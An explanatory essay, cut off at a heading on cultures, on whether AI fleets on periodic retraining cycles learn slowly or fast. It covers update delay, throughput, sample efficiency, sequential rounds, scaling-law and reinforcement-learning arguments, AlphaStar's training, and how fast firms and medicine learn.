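# Do months-long retraining cycles make AI fleets slow or fast learners?

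## How to measure the learning speed of a fleet

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs as a fleet of identical copies that serve different people at once. A fleet's learning speed is how fast its copies improve from the experience they gather. The copies do not normally improve while they work. Their developer collects records of use, trains a new version and releases it weeks or months later. The question of how fast a fleet learns also applies to driverless cars, since one driving system steers many vehicles.

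Sceptics consider AI fleets slow learners because the gap between versions is long, so a model can repeat in March a mistake that a user corrected in January. Others consider them fast learners because one update can pool the experience of millions of sessions and reach every copy at once, which no human population can do.

The answer matters because people offer slow learning as a reason to expect less danger from current AI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning (learning that goes on during use and lasts) and data efficiency among six unsolved problems. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as competent as a human at thinking, planning and learning, will stay out of reach until researchers solve them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* warns that lasting changes to a model's weights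 during use may be closer than most people assume, and that much safety research assumes weights stay fixed. If fleets already learn quickly through ordinary releases, slow learning is not a reason to expect less danger, whether or not anyone solves continual learning.

### Frozen weights and new releases

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights hold what the model has learned.

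Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which it learns general patterns from a vast body of text. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, gives the usual order of the next stages: midtraining, which prepares the model for more specialised material; supervised fine-tuning, which teaches from chosen examples; and reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The developer then tests the model and releases it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so nobody repeats the whole sequence for every correction. A developer can keep the pretrained model and rerun only the later stages, which have supplied a growing part of recent gains.

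Once a version is released, its weights stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because of the freeze, safety testers examine the same model that users will get, and their findings hold until the next release. The freeze also prevents abuse. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily train a model to be racist.

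Another reason to update in batches is catastrophic forgetting, which *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) describes as the decay of older abilities when a model learns new ones through successive rounds of training. Forgetting is less severe in large pretrained models than in small ones, but it still occurs, so developers mix old material with new before training.

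When an assistant remembers a user's name, its weights do not change. The software stores a note and later places it in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The note can help that user a great deal, but it does not help the rest of the fleet.

The exceptions to the freeze are so far experimental. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at six US universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build up. The work has not been peer reviewed.

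### Four quantities behind "slow" and "fast"

Calling a fleet slow can mean that it learns from experience only after a long delay, gathers little experience, needs too much experience to learn each skill, or gets few chances to build on what it has learned. A fleet can do badly on one of these measures and very well on another.

**Update delay** is the time between an experience and the release of weights that reflect it. Suppose that a developer closes its data collection every T days, and then needs L days to train, test and release the new version. An experience from the first day of the period waits almost T days for the collection to close, and one from the last day hardly waits at all. The average wait is half the period, which gives:

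average update delay = T/2 + L

Engineers who study sensor networks have a more general formula. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the average age of the newest report at a receiver as (E[YS] + E[Y²]/2) / E[Y], where Y is the time between reports, S is the time a report takes to arrive, and E denotes an average. With Y fixed at T and S fixed at L, this becomes (TL + T²/2)/T, which is T/2 + L again. With a 90-day cycle and 30 days of processing, the average age is 75 days. Just before a release, the newest experience in the weights is T + L, or 120 days, old.

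*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the harm done by a stale model by the errors it makes on the queries it receives, and weighs that harm against the cost of retraining. If the world has changed only in areas that few users ask about, delaying retraining does little harm.

**Throughput** is the amount of experience that the fleet gathers per unit of calendar time. Only part of it turns into learning, and a rough estimate is:

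yearly gain ≈ interactions per year × usable share × new information per usable interaction

The usable share is often small. Many sessions leave no record of whether the answer was right, and others contain private material that the developer may not use. Many more hold only a local lesson, such as one firm's naming rules, which would help nobody else. The last factor shrinks as users run into the same things. Ten thousand reports of one bug in a popular software library provide little more than one general lesson. The estimate doesn't include the cycle length T, so a fleet with a long delay can still have a large yearly gain. Most of the disagreement over whether fleets are slow or fast learners comes from this.

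**Sample efficiency** describes how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Sceptics have their strongest evidence on this measure. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* puts AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, at more than 2,500 times slower than a human learner. High throughput can make up for poor sample efficiency without improving it. If a fleet needed 2,500 times as much experience as a person, 2,500 copies, each gathering as much experience per day as that person, would reach the skill in the same calendar time, provided that the copies met different situations and that no lesson had to wait for an earlier one.

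The size of the handicap also depends on how much of the human's experience is counted. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours of practice, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that those hours build on roughly two decades of seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. Leaving out those years makes the teenager look far more efficient.

**Sequential rounds** are the number of times a year that a learner can act on its last lesson and learn from the result. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) separate this from sample efficiency in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. A learner deploys its current behaviour, collects B samples, updates, and repeats this I times. Sample efficiency depends on the total number of samples, I × B, while deployment efficiency depends only on I.

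Experiments on simulated walking robots show that a method can need few samples but many deployments. A standard algorithm, SAC, needed fewer samples than the researchers' own method, BREMEN, as long as it could update after every sample, which meant at least 100,000 deployments. When limited to between five and ten deployments, with 100,000 or 200,000 samples in each, SAC often made hardly any progress, while BREMEN still learned to control the robots. The number of deployments needed therefore depends partly on the training method, and a developer that releases updates infrequently can choose methods that need few deployments.

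It also depends on the task. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs, and its regret is the payoff it loses by not always picking the best. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, prove that over N picks, a learner needs only on the order of log N updates to do nearly as well as one that updates after every pick. For 365 million picks, log N is about 20. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a ceiling on regret that is N^(1/B) times the level for constant updating, constants aside, where B here is the number of batches. For the same number of picks, that factor is about 140 for four batches, 2.7 for twenty and 1.01 for 1,750. Going from four updates to twenty can therefore matter a great deal in such a problem, while going from twenty to 1,750 hardly matters. These are ceilings, though,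 and the schedules of Gao and colleagues start with very short batches and lengthen them, which a fixed quarterly calendar does not allow.

In other tasks, a learner can collect little data on later stages until it does well at earlier ones. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage works badly, patients leave, and the doctors collect too few cases to improve the second. In the video game Breakout, a beginner never sees the screen with most of the bricks gone. For a class of such problems, Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of deployments must grow almost in proportion to the number of stages. Larger batches barely help, because making each batch a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of stages to what one round can reach, however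 large the batch already was.

That result is weaker when the learner can encounter every kind of situation from the start. This is partly true of an assistant with millions of users, because people bring it problems at every level of difficulty. A software agent that reaches the forty-first step only after getting the first forty right is more like the doctors.

### A 90-day cycle against a five-hour cycle

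A fleet with one million interactions a day might release an updated model every 90 days or every five hours. These intervals are illustrative, although one developer has released updates about every five hours.

| | 90-day cycle | Five-hour cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions per year | 365 million | 365 million |
| Interactions per update | 90 million | about 208,000 |
| Rounds per year | about 4 | about 1,750 |
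| Average delay before processing (T/2) | 45 days | 2.5 hours |

Suppose further that 2% of interactions are usable and that one usable interaction in a thousand contains something new. Each fleet then collects 7,300 new lessons a year. The 90-day fleet receives them in four batches of about 1,800, while the five-hour fleet receives about four at a time. Measured by yearly experience, the two learn equally fast. But the five-hour fleet can test a correction and revise it the same day, while the 90-day fleet has to wait until the next quarter to revise it.

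The table leaves out L, which can remove most of the difference between the fleets. If training and safety tests took 30 days in both cases, the average delay would be 75 days for the first fleet and just over 30 for the second. The second developer could still release new weights every five hours by running many updates in parallel, each at a different stage of preparation. But the results of each release would not affect a new version until a month later, so the 1,750 releases a year would amount to only about 12 successive rounds of learning. The number of releases equals the number of rounds only when training and testing take less time than the release cycle.

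The claim that yearly experience is the same however often the developer retrains also assumes that the developer saves its data. A 90-day batch contains about 90 examples of a failure that happens once in a million interactions, while only about 20% of five-hour batches contain any. A developer that trained on each small batch and then deleted it would hardly ever see two examples together. Storing the data solves this. *Collect & Infer* (Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how reinforcement learning moved from using each piece of experience once to keeping all of it for reuse at every update. Privacy rules or storage limits can still prevent a developer from keeping its data.

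The example also assumes that an interaction is as likely to contain something new late in a cycle as at the start. In practice, a fleet with fixed weights repeats its common mistakes until the next release, and after the first few thousand records of a mistake, further records add little. The five-hour fleet can remove the mistake within a day, and its users then run into different ones. Riedmiller and colleagues argue that researchers have paid far too little attention to how a learner collects data, compared with how it draws conclusions from them. A fleet's release schedule affects what data it collects, so when interactions are repetitive, the shorter cycle would yield more new information from the same 365 million interactions.

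## The two readings and what each assumes

Yarrow Bouchard, whose Effective Altruism Forum essay is the source of the 2,500 figure for AlphaStar, defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from very little new data. By that definition, a model with thousands of skills can still lack general intelligence if it needed an enormous number of examples to learn each one. Poor sample efficiency does the most harm where examples are scarce or soon out of date. Nearly all recordings of psychotherapy are private, so a learner that needs a thousand times as many sessions as a student does will never get enough of them. In competitive games, players keep inventing new tactics before a slow learner has finished studying the old ones.

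People who hold the fleet view can accept that models learn inefficiently, because they judge a fleet by what all its copies together gain in a year.

### Why sceptics doubt that scale can make up the difference

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), AI interviewer and essayist Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one trained on 100 trillion has had 500,000 times as much.

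Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain the gap. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a leading model at about 5 trillion weights. He then uses a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its data, to work out how much a larger model would help. Researchers at DeepMind fitted this one to several hundred training runs in 2022, and it takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

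L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove. A/N^α is the extra error from having too few weights, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. Patel asks how far a developer could cut D, at the same total error, with as many weights as it liked. He gives only the answer, a factor of about ten, but the steps are short:

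1. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. At the cheapest balance, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the error unchanged, which requires α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β. The DeepMind exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the error from limited size is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the error from limited data.
2. With unlimited weights, the error from limited size disappears. The error from limited data can then grow to 1.82 times its old value before the total is back where it started.
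3. The error from limited data is proportional to 1/D^0.28, so the developer can divide the data by 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

A, B and E cancel, so the factor is the same for small and large models. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. A model with 20 times as many weights, which would match the brain on Patel's count, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. Reducing 10 trillion tokens by the full factor of 8.5 would still leave the model using about 6,000 times as much text as the person.

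The factor of 8.5 applies only to models trained at the balance of size and data that needs the least compute. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than that, because small models cost less to run. For a model trained on ten times as many tokens per weight, the same law implies that unlimited weights would cut its data needs about 34-fold. Repeating the text also helps, since up to four passes over it work almost as well as the same amount of new text. If these two savings multiplied, they would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to a few hundredfold. However, the DeepMind team fitted the law to models with no more than about 16 billion weights, so applying it to an infinitely large model extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The law also holds the training method fixed. Patel's calculation therefore makes a good case that size alone will not close the gap, but it does not rule out a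 better method.

It also describes training from scratch, whereas a fleet's next update starts from a model that already knows a great deal. Patel draws his evidence on this later stage from the market for training data. Companies such as Mercor and Surge hire specialists to write example answers and marking schemes for narrow tasks, including turning old documents into tidy Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each practice task hundreds to thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

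Spending is better evidence about fleets than the count of childhood words, but it is indirect because it measures how much data laboratories choose to buy, which may be far more than they need. A company that will use a skill in billions of sessions has good reason to pay for a hundred experts even if ten would have taught the model most of it.

### How much a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning has its own inefficiency, which the philosopher Toby Ord measures in bits. A score that records only success or failure carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is predictable, averaging about 0.08 bits if a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum for the length of one attempt when developers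 first trained models to reason at length. At that length, a model gains less than 0.0001 bits per token, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token.

Patel expresses the same problem as a product in the Dwarkesh Podcast:

bits per unit of computation = samples per unit of computation × bits per sample

Reinforcement learning does badly on both factors, because each sample requires a long chain of reasoning and the score at the end provides little information. Longer tasks make this worse, since the model has to write more before it gets each score.

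The same limit applies to feedback from users. In the earlier example of a 90-day cycle, 2% of 90 million interactions were usable, or 1.8 million per update. If each produced only a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, the whole quarter would supply at most 1.8 million bits, or about 225 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. But users often give more detailed feedback. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a user who rewrites a 100-word paragraph supplies several hundred bits, although many of them concern the paragraph's subject rather than the model's mistake.

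Training can also extract more information from each attempt. A Dwarkesh Podcast reader points out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by imitating a version of itself that had more time to think. It could compare its whole range of preferred moves with that stronger version's, which gave it hundreds of bits per attempt.

A model can learn quickly even when it receives information at a low rate. Twenty bits are enough to pick one behaviour out of a million, so if the right behaviour is already among the model's candidates, a few dozen scores could in principle be enough to select it. If it is not, the model never succeeds and learns nothing from the scores. Patel argues that this is why developers have to supply expert examples before reinforcement learning can work.

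Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate the size of the inefficiency. By this estimate, giving a model about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning produces the same gain as giving it 100 times as much computation when it answers. Ord concludes that scaling up this kind of training will soon become impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind that ratio are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Even if Ord's ratio is right, it only compares amounts of computation and does not show how much a developer can learn from real use.

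### What copies can share

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, gave the fleet argument its best-known form in 2023. Many copies of a digital model can each learn from something different and then share the result at once, as if 10,000 people all knew a thing as soon as one of them had learned it. Sharing works because the copies have identical weights. Each copy calculates how its own experience should change the weights, and every copy then applies the average of those changes:

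new weights = old weights − step size × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K

Here K is the number of copies, and g₁ to g_K are the directions in which each copy's errors would grow. If all the copies start from the same weights and handle equal amounts of data, the average of these directions is exactly what a single learner would have calculated from all the data, so splitting the work doesn't change the result.

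People can't share what they learn by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and one person's strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to use words, and a sentence carries at most a few hundred bits. Venkatesh Rao makes a similar point in his newsletter Contraptions, where he says that he can offer another person his digested conclusions, but that nobody can think with two lifetimes' worth of raw experience.

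Hinton also reads the comparison with the brain differently from Patel. He points out that a large model has about a hundredth as many connections as a brain yet knows far more facts than any person, and he suggests that its learning method may therefore be better than the brain's at packing knowledge into connections. Because Patel measures how much text a learner needs and Hinton measures how much knowledge each connection holds, a model can do badly on the first measure and well on the second.

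Copies in use do not share weight changes in this way, because their weights are frozen between releases. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that learns from its own life. He argues that systems acting in many places, such as self-driving vehicles, need not learn as individuals, since a developer can pool their experience, train centrally and spread the cost over every copy. Central training is slower than the sharing Hinton describes, because the copies can't benefit from the pooled experience until the next release.

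Patel expects a great deal from merged experience if models become able to learn on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argues that a system whose copies worked throughout the economy and combined their lessons would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a person does. Both his scepticism about current models and his high hopes for later ones rest on the belief that what models lack is the ability to learn during use.

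A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, replied under the essay that the change could come gradually. In that scenario, a developer adds a training run every week and later every day, and real work supplies a growing share of the data. Fleets could then benefit from experience without anyone inventing a new kind of learner, because the release cycle would shorten until the difference between retraining and continual learning mattered little in practice. Each short cycle would still have to produce useful lessons, which poor sample efficiency makes harder.

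### How much of the gap is prior knowledge

One reply to the sceptics, already made for learner drivers, is that people bring years of earlier learning to each new task. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues published an experiment measuring how much this matters in a simple video game. People normally finished the game in under two minutes, but they took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a key. Most of the same changes barely affected a learning program playing a related game, because it had never relied on such knowledge. Much of the human advantage in that game therefore came from what players knew before they started.

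Comparing word counts also leaves out everything a child sees. Researchers estimated in 2006 that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. Over the 200 million seconds a child spends awake by age 12, that adds up to 2 × 10^15 bits, more than ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens at 4 bits each. The child therefore learns from tens of thousands of times fewer words than a model, but receives more bits through the eyes than the model does from text.

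In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the volume of sights and sounds can't be what makes people intelligent. He also rejects the idea that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the genome is too small to hold a trained network. The human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could still have passed on good learning rules and drives.

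These answers are stronger against a complete explanation than against a partial one. People born blind still explore objects by touch, and learning rules refined by evolution may be a large part of the advantage. Better methods can also help programs narrow the gap. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from 2024, builds a model of each game, uses it to plan, and learns repeatedly from old experience. With about two hours of play per game, it beat the human baseline on average across a set of Atari games, although it still did badly in some games with rare rewards and long periods of exploration. It uses extra computation for every moment of play, a trade that a developer with plenty of computing power but little data on a new skill could also make.

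The reply about prior knowledge implies that each new version of a fleet's model should need fewer examples of the next lesson, because it starts with more knowledge than the previous version. But Patel's observation about hundreds of experts per skill concerns models that already have that knowledge. Until someone measures how many examples a trained model needs for a new lesson, neither side can assume that the handicap is small or large.

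### Spreading the cost, and its limits

Patel also concedes that inefficient training can pay for itself. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model that learns this way can be, because its developer spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calls this kind of strategy "learn once deploy many" and expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners in sample efficiency.

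Measured by learning time per use, a fleet's advantage over a person depends on how often the fleet uses a skill. Suppose a skill takes a person 1,000 hours to learn and a model 2,500 times as long. The person might use it 100,000 times in a career, which comes to 36 seconds of learning per use. If the fleet uses it a billion times, the model's 2.5 million hours come to 9 seconds per use. But if only one firm needs the skill, and needs it 10,000 times, the model's learning time rises to 250 hours per use.

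In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that most jobs are full of lessons that are useful to very few people. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her over dinner that this was a textbook task for a trained image classifier. Patel replies that building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the next small task, takes more work than it saves, whereas a human assistant can learn both from a few remarks.

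Even general lessons may run out. Patel expects the first 1,000 copies that work as consultants to learn a great deal, the next 1,000 to learn less, and the millionth to see almost nothing important that the other 999,999 missed. He suggests improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies. In a simple model of this, the frequency of the kth most common lesson is proportional to 1/k^a. The number of different lessons a fleet encounters in n sessions then grows roughly as n^(1/a), and the chance that the next session contains a new one falls as n^(1/a − 1).

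| | a = 2: rare lessons are very rare | a = 1.25: many uncommon lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in different lessons when sessions rise 1,000-fold | about 32-fold | about 250-fold |
| Fall in the chance that the next session holds an unfamiliar lesson | about 32-fold | about 4-fold |

In both columns, 1,000 times as many sessions bring fewer than 1,000 times as many lessons, but the benefit can still be large. With a = 2, the larger fleet meets unfamiliar problems 1/32 as often. With a = 1.25, it keeps finding new lessons, but so many remain that users still meet unfamiliar problems fairly often. The millionth copy is nearly redundant only if the rare lessons are few or unimportant. No one has published a curve showing how often each lesson comes up in office work.

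Patel points out that competition among model developers has become fiercer, even though people had predicted that the company with the most users would pull ahead by learning from them. This suggests that user data has not given any company a runaway lead. The data could still be useful, because several companies with hundreds of millions of users could all have learned similar lessons, and rivals can copy abilities from a model's answers.

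Companies may also refuse to share their experience. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. It expects that to be enough to automate most jobs, but only after AI researchers, human or artificial, have invented a learning method as sample-efficient as a person. It also notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm whose advantage lies in what its staff know has little reason to share that knowledge with a supplier that also serves its competitors. Forethought suggests private versions that learn from one firm's data and work only for that firm, but accepts that they would learn more slowly than a pooled version. They would also lack what Hinton and Drexler regard as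 the fleet's main advantage.

### AlphaStar on both readings

AlphaStar is the sceptics' favourite example, but it also shows how much a group of copies can learn in a few weeks. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes two stages of training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. Then 12 agents, each training its own weights, played in a league against one another and frozen earlier versions for 44 days. Three were the main agents, one for each of the game's races. The other nine were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league.

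Bouchard puts the second stage at 60,000 years of play, while other estimates put it at about 13,300. Vinyals and colleagues do not give a total in years, but they give the numbers needed to work one out. Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second. It used each piece of data twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were new. A step covered 370 milliseconds of game time on average:

25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 44 days ≈ 407,000 days, or about 1,100 years per agent

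That makes about 13,400 years for all 12 agents together, which matches the lower estimate apart from rounding. Counting every step as new would double the total to about 27,000 years, still less than half of 60,000. An earlier version had less practice. DeepMind said that version's agents trained for 14 days and experienced up to 200 years of play each, according to bit-tech.

For the human side of the ratio, Bouchard assumes a professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which is about 23 years of play. This overestimate is meant to favour the machine.

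| Play counted for AlphaStar | Years | Ratio to 23 years of human play |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | about 2,600 |
| All 12 agents | about 13,400 | about 570 |
| One agent | about 1,100 | about 48 |

The ratio of 570, which covers the whole league, is the fairest correction of Bouchard's calculation, because the main agents could not have become so strong without the others. The ratio of 48 compares one player with one player, but it leaves out the training partners' practice. A more realistic human total would raise both ratios. If a professional needed one full year of play, nearly 9,000 hours, the ratio for the whole league would be about 13,400. The sceptics are therefore right that AlphaStar learned far less from each game than people do, even though the figure of 2,500 is based on a wrong total.

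The first stage was much more efficient. At about ten minutes each, the 971,000 recorded games add up to about 18 years of play, less than Bouchard allows for one professional. Imitating them was enough to put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked human players. Climbing from there to the top 0.15% took the other 13,400 years. AlphaStar needed far less play to learn ordinary skills from other players' pooled experience than to learn rare ones by trial and error. The recorded games came from the top 22% of players, so the result depended on having good players to imitate.

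The second stage was very fast in calendar time. After 27 days the agents were in the top 0.5% of players, and after 44 days they had reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Each agent ran 16,000 matches at once, and the copies playing those matches fetched new weights every 10 seconds, which allows about 380,000 updates over 44 days. AlphaStar therefore had both high throughput and many sequential rounds of learning. A fleet that releases new weights four times a year has the throughput but only four rounds a year, so AlphaStar's 44 days do not show how fast such a fleet would learn. AlphaStar also played against itself in a simulator that scored every game automatically, while an assistant's users provide no such automatic score.

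Once training ended, AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed while its opponents kept learning. Blizzard, the game's publisher, changed the set of maps a few weeks before the final test. The researchers did not retrain the agents, which played only on the four of the seven maps that were also in the old set. The rules allowed human players to do the same. Bouchard reports a conjecture among top players that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the same few hundred Grandmasters played it repeatedly and learned how to beat it.

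Vinyals and colleagues did not test that conjecture. They had AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts, and they state that their results do not directly measure how well opponents could exploit it in repeated play. They stopped an earlier round of games, while the rating was still rising, when players identified an account after 50 games. Their training results suggest that the concern is reasonable. In a smaller experiment, adding agents that specialised in finding weaknesses raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824, because the main agents could retrain after each weakness was found. An opponent who finds a weakness in a released version can use it until the next release, and no later version of AlphaStar was released.

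### Assumptions to test

The sceptical reading depends on four assumptions:

- Improvement per example predicts a fleet's progress better than improvement per month does.
- The most valuable lessons are local to one person or firm, or too urgent to wait for the next release.
- A few rounds a year are a serious handicap, because later lessons depend on acting on earlier ones.
- New versions improve mainly through data that laboratories buy or generate, so that the fleet's own experience adds little.

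The fleet reading depends on five:

- Ordinary interactions carry a usable signal of what went right or wrong.
- Lessons from different sessions add up, and do not merely repeat one another.
- A lesson from one user also helps others.
- Users, customers and the law allow the developer to train on the data.
- Testing keeps pace with new versions and catches wrong lessons before they reach every copy.

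## Human populations: how fast people, professions and cultures learn

Whether a fleet seems to learn slowly or fast depends on which people it is compared with, because larger groups take longer to change. One person can correct a mistake within minutes, while a profession may need a decade to change its practice, and a whole culture can keep the same tools for centuries. A fleet that gets new weights every three months looks slow compared with a single apprentice, but fast compared with the medical profession.

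### One person: minutes to months

People who put on prism goggles, which shift everything in view to one side, miss when they throw a ball at a target. After a few dozen throws, they hit it again. When they take the goggles off, their next throws miss on the opposite side, so the practice changed more than their deliberate aim.

Adjusting an existing skill in this way takes minutes. Becoming competent at a job usually takes months, because a newcomer has to learn hundreds of things, and many of them make sense only after others. A trainee who sees a result every five minutes can act on nearly 100 lessons in an eight-hour day. One person therefore has very good sample efficiency and, where results come quickly, a great many sequential rounds. A forester who waits 30 years to see how a plantation turns out gets very few. Individuals are weakest on throughput, because each can gather at most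 one lifetime of experience.

### Firms: learning curves and forgetting

In 1936, the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. The usual formula for such a learning curve is:

hours for the nth unit = hours for the first unit × n^(−b)

With b = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the hours per aircraft by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8, and the hundredth aircraft takes about 23% of the hours of the first. The formula includes the number of units built but not the time taken, so a firm that produces faster also reduces its hours per aircraft faster. In the terms used for fleets, its learning depends on throughput.

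American yards took 244 days to build the first Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel of the Second World War, and about 40 days to build a typical one by 1943. Better equipment explains part of that gain. In 1990, Linda Argote, who studies how organisations learn, published an analysis of these yards with Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple. They allowed for forgetting by replacing total output with a stock of knowledge that can shrink:

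knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + ships built this month

An ordinary learning curve assumes λ = 1, meaning a yard loses no knowledge over time. Argote and her colleagues estimated λ at about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would keep 0.75^12, or about 3%, of its knowledge after a year. In 2007, the economist Peter Thompson repeated the analysis with better records and found much slower forgetting, so 3% is probably far too low.

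Argote's team also found that yards that opened late started out more productive than the early yards had, but once a yard was running, it no longer seemed to gain from what other yards learned. A 1995 study by Eric Darr, Argote and Epple found a similar barrier among 36 pizza shops. Shops learned from others with the same owner but not from those with different owners, although they all sold the same pizzas under the same brand.

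A fleet has an advantage in both retaining and sharing what it learns. Saved weights do not decay with disuse, so a model loses a skill only if its developer trains it further or replaces it. One owner also controls every copy, although the customers whose work supplies the experience may refuse to share it, like the pizza shops.

### Medicine and the 17-year figure

The best-known estimate of how long a whole profession takes to learn is 17 years, which writers on health policy often give as the average time research takes to reach medical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and concluded that few of them were comparable.

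Three of the papers give a figure of 17 years, but they measure different things. Balas and Boren added up delays from separate studies, each covering one part of the path from original research to use. One of those parts took between 6 and 13 years, so their total should have been a range of 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues traced five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of papers. Those generations spanned 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gives 17 years as the longest time from discovering a drug to selling it, and 12 as the average. Morris and colleagues suggest that the estimates may agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories don't reach back far enough to reveal longer delays. They also note that only one study followed research all the way into practice. Most stopped at a publication,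 an official guideline or a drug's approval.

The 17 years are also a poor match for a fleet's update delay because they start when someone begins to investigate a question, while a fleet's delay starts when the experience happens. The time from a published result to a guideline is a closer match. Its median was 8 years in one British study in the review, and another found averages of 9 years for mental health and 13 for heart disease. Even these figures may overstate the delay, because a guideline can cite an old paper that doctors acted on long before.

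Testing takes up much of the wait. In a set of American AIDS trials, the median time from registering a trial to publishing it was 5.5 years, of which running the trial took 2.6. In a separate study, American drugs took about 7.5 years to get from the start of clinical testing to approval. Morris and colleagues accept that some delay is necessary for safety. In their review's example of what can happen without it, doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years, with no evidence that it worked. Clot-dissolving drugs, which did have good evidence behind them, took six years to become a standard recommendation.

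Delay also lowers the return on research. A group that included two of the review's authors had earlier calculated that British spending on heart research earned a return of 9% a year in better health if the benefits took 17 years to arrive. The return rose to 13% with a delay of 10 years and fell to 6% with a delay of 25 years.

Medicine can learn a lot each year despite the long delay, because thousands of projects run at once and new findings reach doctors every week. Like the developer in the earlier example, who releases weights every five hours after 30 days of testing, medicine gets frequent updates that each took a long time to prepare.

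The delay also depends on how much people want the result. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) discusses how vaccine developers might cut the delay from 17 years to 17 months. British regulators authorised a vaccine within 11 months of the publication of the virus's genome. Developers could move that fast because they drew on decades of earlier vaccine research, so only the last stages were quick.

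### How fast cultures change

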